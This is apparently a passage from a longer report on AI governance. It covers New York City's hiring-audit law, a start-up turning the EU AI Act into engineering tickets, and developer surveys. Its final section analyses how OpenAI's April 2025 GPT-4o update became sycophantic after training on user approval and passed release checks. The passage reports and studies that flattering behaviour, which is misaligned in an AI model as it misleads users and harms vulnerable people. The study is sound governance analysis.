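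The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city at the time, they found 14 reports and 12 notices. They did not apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants.

Nobody can calculate a compliance rate from this result of about 5%, as Wright and colleagues explain. An employer without a published audit may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool doesn't "substantially assist" anyone. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, and the researchers call this "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them, which was surely true for some.

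The published results looked good, with only 9 of the 386 ratios below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits in their sample. The two findings are mostly compatible, because one audit can contain more than twenty ratios and a single low one is enough to count. Both samples leave out results that employers chose not to publish. Groves, Metcalf, Kennedy and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Auditors they interviewed thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

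Misaligned incentives fit this best among the explanations that Schiff and colleagues offer for lost requirements. The lawyers and engineers at these companies had little reason to misunderstand each other about a ratio. But an employer that publishes a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination. Wright and colleagues calculate that the city can fine an employer at most about $547,500 for a year of daily violations, and a federal discrimination case can cost far more. A cautious lawyer could well advise a client to risk the fine, particularly if the city never asks about compliance.

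### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. He called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had examined the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

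According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these bias audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement. The department had a formal workbook for such reviews and could ask the city's technology office for help, but it used neither in these cases. That looks like the failure of knowledge management that Schiff and colleagues describe, because the city government had the expertise but the people making the decisions didn't use it.

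More fundamentally, researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had already identified all 32 companies in the sample as having published audits. The counts of one problem and 17 therefore exclude employers that published nothing, where one would expect the worst violations.

For those employers, the department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's information line, with complaints about hiring tools. Three quarters of the calls never reached the department, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer. Applicants would have had trouble complaining even if the hotline had worked, because the department asks people, in its FAQ, to include the name and type of the tool, and an applicant whose employer has given no notice is unlikely to know either.

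A list of the tools employers use would let the department look for missing audits without waiting for complaints, but no such list exists, and there is no central collection of the audits. The city publishes a yearly list of the algorithmic tools its own agencies use, but it relies on the agencies to report them, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

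The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Those it accepted included better complaint handling, more technical help and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. It also would not commit to fully investigating the 17 potential violations in the Comptroller's report, so it remains unclear how many were real. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller concluded that the department does have this power but rarely used it.

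### What changed in 2026

The department now has less reason to cite a lack of resources. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, describes a bigger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division under Commissioner Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Levine's early priorities include algorithmic decision-making, pricing and subscriptions, and it is too early to tell how much of the new capacity will go to hiring software.

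The duties appear to be the same as in 2023. In August 2026 the department's page on the law still listed a missing audit, summary or notice as the grounds for complaint, under a note that enforcement "will begin" on 5 July 2023. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic and automated employment decision tools affect employees.

Other states have not copied the test. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) compares two of them. Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires detailed notices but no bias audit, though courts may consider an employer's own testing in a discrimination case. Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect since January 2026, but Cunningham and Witt mention no prescribed metric. Engineers in Illinois therefore have a clearer goal than those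 in New York, but less guidance on how to measure whether they have met it.

### A weak public measurement or none

Defenders of Local Law 144 can argue that publishing a flawed number is better than publishing none. Wright and colleagues partly agree, despite their results. They expect the law to work mainly by making employers pause, measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them. One company told them it had stopped using such tools for New York City jobs but kept them elsewhere. Publication also made the criticism possible, since without it Gerchick and colleagues would have had no audits to collect and the Comptroller could not have checked the department's review of the 32 companies.

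However, a weak measurement can reassure people who should be worried. Gerchick and colleagues quote a vendor that claimed its audit ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". The public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. Another auditor said that tools had "passed", though for some of them it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants.

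The reply seems right about researchers and regulators, who can spot a bad audit and compare it with others. It is weaker for job seekers, who were supposed to use the audits to decide where to apply. The Cornell students often failed to find the documents, and Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports explained enough to guide an applicant's decision. It is unknown whether the law has reduced discrimination, because some employers kept their audits private.

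Some of the repairs would be easy. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register a compliant audit with the agency before they use a tool, and the agency to publish all audits in one place. Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer claims to give the score. They also suggest a minimum ratio, though they concede that any minimum would be arbitrary. A minimum would give engineers a target, but on its own it would also give employers with low ratios another reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to them, so the register and the wider definition would probably have to come first.

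## A start-up turns the AI Act into engineering tasks

Unlike New York's employers and their software vendors, the people responsible for compliance and the engineers at a small AI company may work side by side. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, followed a start-up with about ten developers as it tried to turn the EU AI Act into ordinary engineering work. Eight weeks after a 90-minute workshop, the developers had a logging system they liked and a set of architecture diagrams they considered almost worthless.

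### From the legal text to 14 requirements

The company makes AI software that supports training and work in industrial settings. None of its products is high-risk, so the Act's technical requirements did not apply to it, but management wanted to be ready in case that changed. The company was already certified under the management standard ISO/IEC 42001, but that standard covers only a company's procedures, so the developers could not use it to find out what the Act requires of each system, such as what to log.

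Simon Jarvers was the company's AI governance officer and also studied it as a researcher at the Technical University of Munich, an approach social scientists call insider action research. The harmonised standards were not ready, so Jarvers worked from the Act itself and drew on earlier consultations with legal scholars about its ambiguities. Jarvers arrived at 14 requirements under six headings: technical documentation, data governance, risk management, transparency, performance evaluation, and human oversight and monitoring. Jarvers set aside the duties that mainly concern management or outside assessors, then adapted the list to the company's products with the chief technology officer (CTO).

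The workshop took place in November 2025. Management allowed at most ninety minutes for it, and Jarvers fitted it into a two-day strategy meeting that was already scheduled. Eight people took part: three AI engineers, four full-stack developers (who work on both the visible interface and the servers behind it) and a product owner, who decides what the team builds next.

After a short presentation, they split into three groups. Each group took two of the six headings and wrote down what the company already did, what the product needed and what the team could do about each requirement. The schedule allowed 40 minutes for this, or less than nine minutes per requirement on average. One participant said the requirements "could mean everything and nothing".

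The participants then placed the 14 strategies on a chart of impact against effort, discussing each until they agreed. Transparency and human oversight ended up in or near the corner for quick wins, with high impact and little effort. Logging, accuracy metrics and the rest of performance evaluation became big projects, with high impact and a lot of effort. Technical documentation, data governance and risk management were placed in the "money pit", with little impact and a lot of effort.

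Jarvers refined the strategies with Orestis Papakyriakopoulos, a researcher in Munich with no ties to the company, and agreed on a 12-month plan with the CTO. The tasks went into Jira, the software in which the developers tracked their other work. Bug fixes in the same queue can still take priority, but somebody has to decide to postpone the governance tasks.

### What happened to three of the tickets

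Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos report on three tasks in detail, one for each of the reactions they saw among the developers.

| Requirement | What the company did | Time | What remained open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging (Article 12) | Two developers installed a tool that records each step of the AI's work | 32 person-hours | The log doesn't identify the person who checked a result |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | Checked the chatbot and recorded the assessment | 2 hours | Nothing, in the company's own judgement |
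| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Jarvers interviewed three developers and drew architecture diagrams with them | 8 hours | The rest of the documentation that the Act lists |

The developers wanted the log regardless of the AI Act, because customers' error reports were often incomplete. With Langfuse, an open-source tool that records the inputs and outputs of language models, an engineer could "trace exactly what happened". Article 12 requires automatic records for a different purpose, to help people identify risks and monitor a system after release, but one tool could serve both purposes. The work still competed with a customer's deadline, and when the installation ran into trouble on the first day, the CTO allowed only one more day.

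For certain high-risk systems, Article 12 also requires a record of which person verified a result, but the company's log identifies only the customer organisation. Developers seldom need that person's name to find a bug, though an investigator would need it to establish whether a human checked the result. The developers built the part of the requirement that overlapped with debugging, and the rest never reached the architecture. Recording who verified each result would mean changing how the software handles logins, and might conflict with those people's privacy. The company broke no rule, since it had no high-risk product, but a maker of such products could easily leave out the same information and believe it had met the requirement.

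The disclosure requirement needed no engineering because the chatbot already had a name resembling that of a well-known chatbot, a familiar AI icon next to it, and an opening message warning users that AI can make mistakes. The check covered what the interface displays, but not whether users notice it. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos found that the team had also been meeting the human oversight and cybersecurity requirements without thinking of them as compliance. The developers had designed human oversight into the product to make it feel like co-creation, and the company already held a cybersecurity certificate for business reasons.

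The developers were least enthusiastic about technical documentation. The diagrams showed the system at three levels: among its users and neighbouring systems, as a set of large building blocks, and inside the most important blocks. The developers called the diagrams' usefulness beyond compliance "negligible" and worried about the work of keeping them up to date. The European Commission had also not yet published the simplified form that the Act promises to small companies, so the team might have had to rewrite its documentation later. The developers were similarly unenthusiastic about formal risk management. They already looked for risks when they debugged and reviewed code, and they thought the process in Article 9 existed for auditors.

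They may well have been right about their own needs. But a governance team can need such a diagram, as in the online shop example, and the start-up's governance officer may have learned the most from its diagrams.

### Who benefits from a requirement?

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos explain the three reactions by who benefits from a requirement, a question that came up during the workshop. Developers care about making the product work, so they put effort into requirements that help users or themselves, but treat those that seem to help only auditors as boxes to tick. This suggests that a fairly easy fix is to let developers work out for themselves what a rule is good for. Some of them did, and one wrote afterwards that governance now seemed "less like a necessary evil".

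The division of labour fits this explanation. Two developers spent 32 hours on the log, while the governance officer took charge of the diagrams. The chart is weaker support than it looks, because the participants apparently decided for themselves what "impact" meant. If they took it to mean a better product, requirements that serve auditors were bound to score low, and the chart adds no independent evidence for the explanation.

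Data governance fits less well. It also ended up in the money pit, but the main difficulty was that nobody knew what to do. The company builds on other firms' models and doesn't train its own, so the team struggled to find anything in Article 10 that it could act on. Developers can't judge whom a rule benefits if they can't tell what it requires.

Limited time is a bigger problem for the repair. Even after participants had spent an hour and a half finding overlaps between governance requirements and product improvements, seven of the eight agreed in the post-workshop survey that the two compete "for limited time and resources".

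The study has several limits, most of which Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos acknowledge. It covers one company, with willing managers, existing certificates and no high-risk product, and the detailed follow-up lasted eight weeks. No second team received the same 14 requirements by email for comparison, so it is unclear how much the workshop added. Jarvers designed and led the workshop, carried out part of the work and assessed the result. An outside facilitator and an independent supervisor reduced the risk of bias, but participants filled in the surveys before they left, for a colleague who worked on governance, and the surveys asked for their names. Some of the change in attitude could therefore be politeness. The study is a good record of how one team translated a law and where it stopped, but it is weak evidence that such workshops work in general.

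### A survey about privacy law

A larger study of an older law allows a rough check. In *From Regulation to Engineering*, Ayalon, Toch and colleagues (2026) surveyed 156 software developers in the United States about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The survey ran from March to June 2020, about two years after the law took effect. They asked developers how much the GDPR mattered, what they thought of privacy, which privacy measures they built, and what they thought their organisation expected of them, which the paper calls the privacy climate. One statement about this climate concerned whether management is sincere in its efforts to protect users' data.

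Ayalon and colleagues then estimated how strongly the answers were linked. A coefficient of 0.5 means that developers who score one standard deviation higher on one measure score half a standard deviation higher on the other, with the model's other variables held constant.

| Link | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Importance of the GDPR → privacy measures | 0.695 |
| Importance of the GDPR → climate | 0.456 |
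| Climate → attitudes | 0.414 |
| Attitudes → privacy measures | 0.353 |
| Climate → privacy measures | 0.019 (not significant) |

The route through climate and attitudes is the product of its three steps:

0.456 × 0.414 × 0.353 ≈ 0.067

The indirect link from climate to practice is statistically significant, but only about a tenth as strong as the direct link from importance to practice. Climate has no detectable direct link to what developers build. In these data, a supportive organisation is associated with better practice only to the extent that its developers also think differently about privacy.

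This seems to support Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, since developers who find a law meaningful report doing more about it. However, one of the statements about the law's importance was "Since the GDPR, we are collecting less personal information". That describes a practice, so the strongest link may partly reflect asking about nearly the same thing twice. Because the survey was conducted at a single point in time, it also can't rule out that doing a lot for privacy leads developers to regard the law as important, rather than the other way round.

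At least 79% of the developers agreed with every statement in favour of privacy, yet 43% said they occasionally or often collected as much personal data as possible in case they needed it later. Ayalon and colleagues left the question about this practice out of their model because it describes the opposite of a privacy measure.

Two earlier studies they cite are more discouraging. Horstmann and others gave 30 professional developers a task in a laboratory, with explicit reminders about privacy and an expert to consult, and most of the resulting software still did not comply with the GDPR. Prybylo and others surveyed 362 members of software teams in 23 countries. Developers at companies with a chief privacy officer had more confidence in their company's privacy measures, but the outcomes were no better. A well-liked governance officer could likewise raise confidence without improving outcomes.

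### Useful but too much work

*Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development*, by Schrader, Schön and colleagues, gives a more direct test, because they asked separately whether a duty is relevant and whether it is feasible. Agile teams build software in short cycles, often two or three weeks long. The paper's 12-item guideline attaches the Act's duties to routines these teams already have, such as the "Definition of Done", a checklist that work must pass before the team considers it finished. Eleven practitioners rated each item from 1 to 5 and then explained their ratings in interviews.

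Regular human review of AI outputs received a median of 5 for both relevance and feasibility. Documenting how AI has influenced a piece of work received 4 for relevance but only 3 for feasibility, and drew the survey's only "strongly disagree". Participants supported the principle but objected to the effort, especially in teams with no established place for such records. One said that the items are realistic only if they "become part of daily work". So people can see the point of a record and still not want to keep it, which we would not predict by asking who benefits.

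The comparison is imperfect because recording AI's influence on a piece of work is a different task from drawing a system's architecture. The participants also judged the guideline on paper. Only one of the eleven had the job title of software developer, and the "strongly disagree" came from a sales manager.

Schrader and colleagues also found that nobody owned compliance by default. Participants preferred to share it across the team rather than leave it to the product owner or a compliance officer alone. That is reasonable as long as someone still has to answer for each task. Otherwise, responsibility can become scattered, as Schiff and colleagues warn. One participant suggested "AI champions" to coordinate the work. Another thought that regulatory changes did not belong in a team's regular review meeting because they need coordination across the organisation. In a company with ten developers,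 the CTO can settle such a question quickly, but in a large company, teams that settle it alone may reach different answers.

### Translators without authority

In both studies, someone has to translate between lawyers and engineers. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness*, call this bridging work. They held interviews and workshops with practitioners at a range of companies and concluded that the work is critical and "underrecognized". The people who did it often attached it to projects that already had support, much as Jarvers did with the strategy meeting. Before the start-up's workshop, governance there had existed mainly in Jarvers's head and in documents that colleagues seldom opened.

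Some people do this work without having it in their job description. *Responsible AI Practices* (Ruster, 2025), a review of the research, summarises interviews by Rakova and others in which poorly aligned incentives meant that much of the work was left to volunteers or went unrecognised. People who hold an official post may also have little power. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) examines ethics staff in technology companies that judged success by product performance. The staff had no formal authority, so they had to rely on personal influence, and they took considerable personal risks when they pressed a point. These risks could be particularly acute for people from marginalised backgrounds.

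Engineers can be in the same position. Ruster also describes a study by Widder and others, in which software engineers identified a wide range of ethical problems without a checklist but often did nothing about them because they feared for their income, their next job or their visa. Asking these engineers whom a requirement benefits would achieve little, because they already know.

These studies rely on what ethics staff and engineers say about their employers, and managers might describe the same decisions differently. Still, the studies suggest that the start-up was close to a best case. Jarvers had a formal post, a CTO who cooperated and colleagues who attended during paid hours. A governance officer without these advantages could run the same workshop and see none of the tickets completed. The question of who benefits is mainly about what developers think, but at the start-up the CTO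 decided how many days to spend on the log.

### Is there a gap to bridge?

In *The Gaps that Never Were*, Ruster and Davis (2025) reject the idea of a gap between principles and practice. They argue that the metaphor implies that the two are separate, that work moves in a straight line from one to the other, and that neither changes in the meantime. In fieldwork with three start-ups that were reworking both, they found that principles and practices were intertwined, influenced each other in no fixed order and changed over time. Researchers have produced many toolkits and frameworks for bridging the gap, yet the problem persists, which Ruster and Davis take as a reason to question the metaphor before anyone builds more toolkits. In her thesis, *Prototyping Proactive Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster suggests a hive or a jazz duet as alternative images.

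Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos accept much of this, and their own case supports it. The developers wanted a log for reasons unrelated to Article 12 and had built human oversight into the product before anyone described it as a legal requirement, so they were not following a rule from the lawyers in either case.

Even so, a start-up can't rewrite a law such as Article 12 when it learns something from practice, as it can with its own principles. An authority can check whether a log identifies the person who verified a result. If it doesn't, it makes sense to speak of a gap, because something definite is missing. The objection is much stronger where the law is open-ended, as with "an appropriate level of accuracy", because engineers have no definite meaning to lose.

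The two camps are also closer in practice than their titles suggest. In their 2020 paper on closing the gap, Schiff and colleagues recommended a flexible, iterative and participatory impact assessment, a process that can hardly be completed in one step. The disagreement matters most after something has gone wrong. Someone who believes in a gap would look for the step at which the rule got lost, whereas Ruster and Davis would look at how the team's understanding of the rule changed during the work.

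A third position may be more useful to an engineer than either. According to the University of Helsinki's *The Narrowing of Values*, some narrowing of a principle is inevitable, because nobody can take every action it might call for. It is better to ask how easily people can reverse the narrowing, particularly when outsiders complain. At the start-up, someone could revise the note on disclosure in an afternoon. Adding people's names to the log would require work on the login system, so that choice deserved more thought before the two developers started. No outsider could complain about either choice, because the workshop included only staff. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos acknowledge that their method cannot replace involving the people a system affects.

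### When everyone wants to stop trafficking

Do-Ngoc and Carmel also dislike the word "gap", but they identify points at which ethical concerns disappear. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they interviewed 14 people who design, study or govern AI systems meant to combat human trafficking. They chose this field because in an ordinary technology company, one can always suspect that profit pushed a principle aside. The people they interviewed broadly shared a purpose, and their systems existed to serve it.

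They still disagreed about what the purpose required. One interviewee's organisation runs a chatbot for people who may be victims of exploitation. Its developers consider any trace of a conversation dangerous, because an abuser may be looking over the user's shoulder. The chatbot therefore has no accounts, stores no IP addresses, resets after two hours of inactivity and has a button for leaving quickly. Another interviewee investigates trafficking on the dark web and wants as many traces as possible, because they lead to traffickers. The investigator called protecting data at all costs "kind of a hindrance to the cause". Both would say they protect privacy, but by that the investigator means handling the data lawfully and securely.

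Concerns disappeared at four points. Some people never saw the problem. When asked whether demographic indicators could lead to profiling by nationality or race, one interviewee who works on data-driven investigations replied, "I don't know how much more to add to that, sorry". Others saw a problem but gave it less weight than something else, as the dark-web investigator did with privacy. Working with the police did not automatically lead to that judgement. A colleague in the field who also builds tools for law enforcement considered limits on identifying individuals "completely justified for human rights", even though they made investigations harder.

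Some interviewees reached a judgement but could not act on it. A researcher with a prototype for detecting forced labour at sea wanted to spend time with the people who would use the tool, but the fellowship provided no money, contacts or mandate for this, and the researcher lost motivation. A technology developer instead argued that ethics is the responsibility of whoever applies a tool, not whoever builds it. Some concerns did shape a design, but the design had little effect. One model was not deployed, another had few users, and some tools ended when the staff who looked after them left.

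The interviewees who managed to act on their concerns tended to have time, experience of more than one profession, and a mandate. One team decided not to store photographs of workers, although frontline staff wanted them, because a leak or misuse could do too much harm. A member credited the team's careful fieldwork to the "luxury of time" at a research institute. The seven start-up employees who complained about competing demands probably lacked that time.

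The evidence is limited to fourteen people's accounts of their own work, and many of these people were recruited through contacts or referrals. Do-Ngoc and Carmel did not observe the systems in use or interview survivors, so they cannot say which designs protected anyone.

The interviews also do not rule out incentives as an explanation. The sample included people from commercial firms, and one who sells software for assessing supply chains said that "we still need to drive revenue first". Charities have a similar problem. An adviser to charities said that "the customer of a non-profit project is the donor", not the person the project is supposed to help.

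The interviews count against the idea that incentives alone explain the losses. If the investigator's wish to catch traffickers also counts as an incentive, then every preference does, and the explanation no longer predicts anything. A larger fine or a bonus might have changed what the supply-chain company did. It would not have alerted someone to a risk of profiling they had never thought about, or given a researcher the budget and mandate they lacked. At the start-up, a bonus for compliance might have got the technical documentation finished sooner, but the team still would not have known what Article 10 requires of a company that trains no models.

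## How a written rule on sycophancy missed GPT-4o's release tests

OpenAI wrote its own rule against sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them against their interest. It included examples of good and bad answers, and it had no legislator's wording to interpret. Yet in April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that praised users excessively, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of the company's two accounts, acknowledges that the release process had no specific test for sycophancy.

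### A rule with examples but no threshold

The *Model Spec* (2025) is OpenAI's published set of rules for how its models should behave. The version of 11 April 2025, two weeks before the GPT-4o update, has a rule headed "Don't be sycophantic". The assistant may sympathise with a user's opinion but should not change its own stance "solely to agree with the user". In one example, a user asks what the assistant thinks of a haiku. A reply that only praises the poem breaks the rule. The compliant reply also praises it, but suggests an improvement and mentions that the lines don't follow the traditional syllable pattern.

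*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that users can ask OpenAI's models for flattery, but the models are not supposed to drift into it because users seem to enjoy it. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec, and people from several departments approve the final text. The company calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation". It describes much of the writing as "translation", because the writers condense existing work on behaviour, safety and policy into something simpler. They write mainly for people, including OpenAI's own staff, and usually aim for behaviour zero to three months ahead of the current models, so a reader can't tell from the text alone which rules the next release already has to meet.

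The Spec is more precise than most company policies, since an engineer can use the haiku example to judge a single reply. But it isn't quite a requirement, because its rule on sycophancy doesn't limit how often a model may flatter people before OpenAI has to hold it back, or specify who must check.

### Four checks before release

OpenAI lists four kinds of checks for new ChatGPT model versions. The last is an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with those of other users.

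| Check | What it measured | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, on fixed sets of prompts | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | Whether the model feels helpful, respectful and in line with the Model Spec | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No figures published, but the update went ahead |
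| A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |

Only the safety evaluations could formally block a release. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to block a launch. It also checks potentially frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or bioweapons.

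OpenAI had no release test for its written rule on sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work had not yet entered the release process. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced in February 2025 that OpenAI was publishing a first set of prompts for evaluating models against the Spec, which gave the company some material to build on. The expert testers were the closest substitute for a test because they knew the Spec well and used the model at length, but they reported impressions rather than numbers like those from the offline evaluations and the A/B test.

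### Approval as both reward and test

The update changed how the model used feedback and memory, and added newer data. In reinforcement learning, engineers have a model write replies, score them with several reward signals, and adjust the model to favour replies with high scores. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety, agreement with the Model Spec and whether users like the reply. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

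An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank reply to the haiku scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the primary signal has the rest, the total rewards are:

- frank reply: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w
- flattering reply: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The flattering reply wins when w exceeds one third. Suppose w starts at 0.25 and two separate changes each add 0.05. Either change alone brings w to 0.30, and the frank reply still wins, but both together bring it to 0.35, and the model learns to flatter. OpenAI's engineers often test adjustments independently before combining them, and each change in the GPT-4o update had looked beneficial on its own. Testing the combined model could have revealed the problem only if one of the tests measured flattery.

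The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it also counted thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI had trained the model partly to win approval and then checked whether people approved of it. A larger trial would have measured approval more precisely, but it would not have shown whether the model deserved it.

### The decision to release

OpenAI describes the final decision as a choice between favourable numbers and "the subjective flags of the expert testers". It chose to launch because the people who tried the update had liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call". A tester who wanted a delay had no sycophancy score to weigh against the approval ratings, and there was no agreed level of tester concern that would block the release.

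The decision is easier to criticise now than it was at the time. If any uneasy tester could block an update, OpenAI might also lose many good ones. It has not published how often testers had doubts about earlier versions that turned out fine. With a record of past warnings and their outcomes, managers could have judged how much weight these doubts deserved, and keeping one would have taken very little effort.

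*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, makes the decision look worse. It reports that the A/B test came before the vibe check, and that users were more likely to return daily to this version, known internally as HH. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then found that HH validated users and prolonged conversations too readily. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

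OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if staff used the word "sycophancy" on Slack but not in their formal feedback. The difference affects which of Schiff and colleagues' explanations fits. If the testers had only a vague feeling, OpenAI failed to turn what they knew into something managers could use, which is a failure of knowledge management. If they had named the problem, managers knew about it and gave more weight to the usage figures, which points to misaligned incentives.

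Some of the reporters' sources are anonymous, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in presenting the release as an honest mistake. The Slack channel makes it very likely that someone had recognised the problem. Incentives probably played a part, since the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had by then become an important measure of success. Even so, a bad score on an agreed test would have been harder to overrule than a team's impression.

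### Back to a version that also flattered

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, and users complained almost at once. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, the complaints and two days of monitoring had revealed the sycophancy that all four checks missed. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

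OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In it, OpenAI promised better training, more testing by users and more choice of personalities. The account didn't mention the testers' doubts or the missing test, so a reader would have looked for the fault in training rather than in the decision to release.

The rollback also solved only part of the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to a version from late March, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept that version because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. An update that was available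 for only a few days can't account for all of these cases, and the versions that OpenAI kept may matter more.

### Can bad behaviour now block a release?

In its fuller account, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". On paper, this would give expert testers' objections the weight they lacked in April. The company also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, consider an additional trial with volunteers, and publish known limitations even for small updates. It did not specify who makes the final decision or how strong a tester's objection has to be to block a launch.

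Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI has used this power, because a blocked update may never become public. One later release suggests that data from users can still outweigh a bad test result. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) is a system card, the test report a developer publishes with a new model, and covers the models that became ChatGPT's defaults in August 2026. In deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% for the previous model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which means unacceptable replies tripled. OpenAI acknowledged that the decline was statistically significant but released the model anyway, because online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable replies.

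This is better evidence than the 2025 A/B test because the experiments measured harmful replies, not just user satisfaction. But self-harm conversations are a small share of traffic, so an online experiment can miss a change that a targeted test detects. OpenAI said it would keep monitoring and investigate the discrepancy.

OpenAI has made passing some other behavioural tests mandatory. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that a model must pass before staff can use it widely as a coding agent. OpenAI introduced them after a security incident to address the risk of a model taking harmful actions, so they are not evidence that flattery can stop a release.

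### Sycophancy scores since 2025

OpenAI later started measuring sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports that the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 on an offline test where lower is better, compared with 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.040 for its reasoning version. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The card does not give the underlying rates, so it's unclear how many sycophantic replies remained. Two months later, the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced tests for emotional reliance, one of the subjects that had not moved beyond research by April.

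The August 2026 card includes a test for emotional reliance but has no section on sycophancy. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that it assesses sycophancy separately, so it may still test for it without publishing a score.

A published score doesn't prevent a release either. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, lists sycophancy among the "concerning propensities" it measures. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reports that the sycophancy score rose from 0.07 for Grok 4 to 0.19 for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1. The version without reasoning scored 0.23, according to Gizmodo's *They Updated Grok. It's Very Eager to Please*. xAI released both versions. These scores can't be compared with OpenAI's because the companies use different tests.

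The rest of the Model Spec got its first full set of tests in March 2026, almost two years after the document's first version. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that cover 225 clauses. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades each reply from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counts as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Instant in 82% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Part of the improvement comes from grading older models against rules that OpenAI has changed since it trained them.

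The suite has fewer than three conversations per clause on average, so a model could fail every conversation for a typical clause and lose less than half a percentage point overall. A high overall score therefore doesn't rule out another failure like GPT-4o's. Guo and Wolfe call the results "low-resolution" and present the suite as a complement to the more detailed tests that inform release decisions. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan proposes that developers report an evaluation for every behaviour in their published rules or explain why they have none. If OpenAI had done this in April 2025, anyone who read the list would have seen that it had no evaluation for sycophancy.

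### When the test becomes a target

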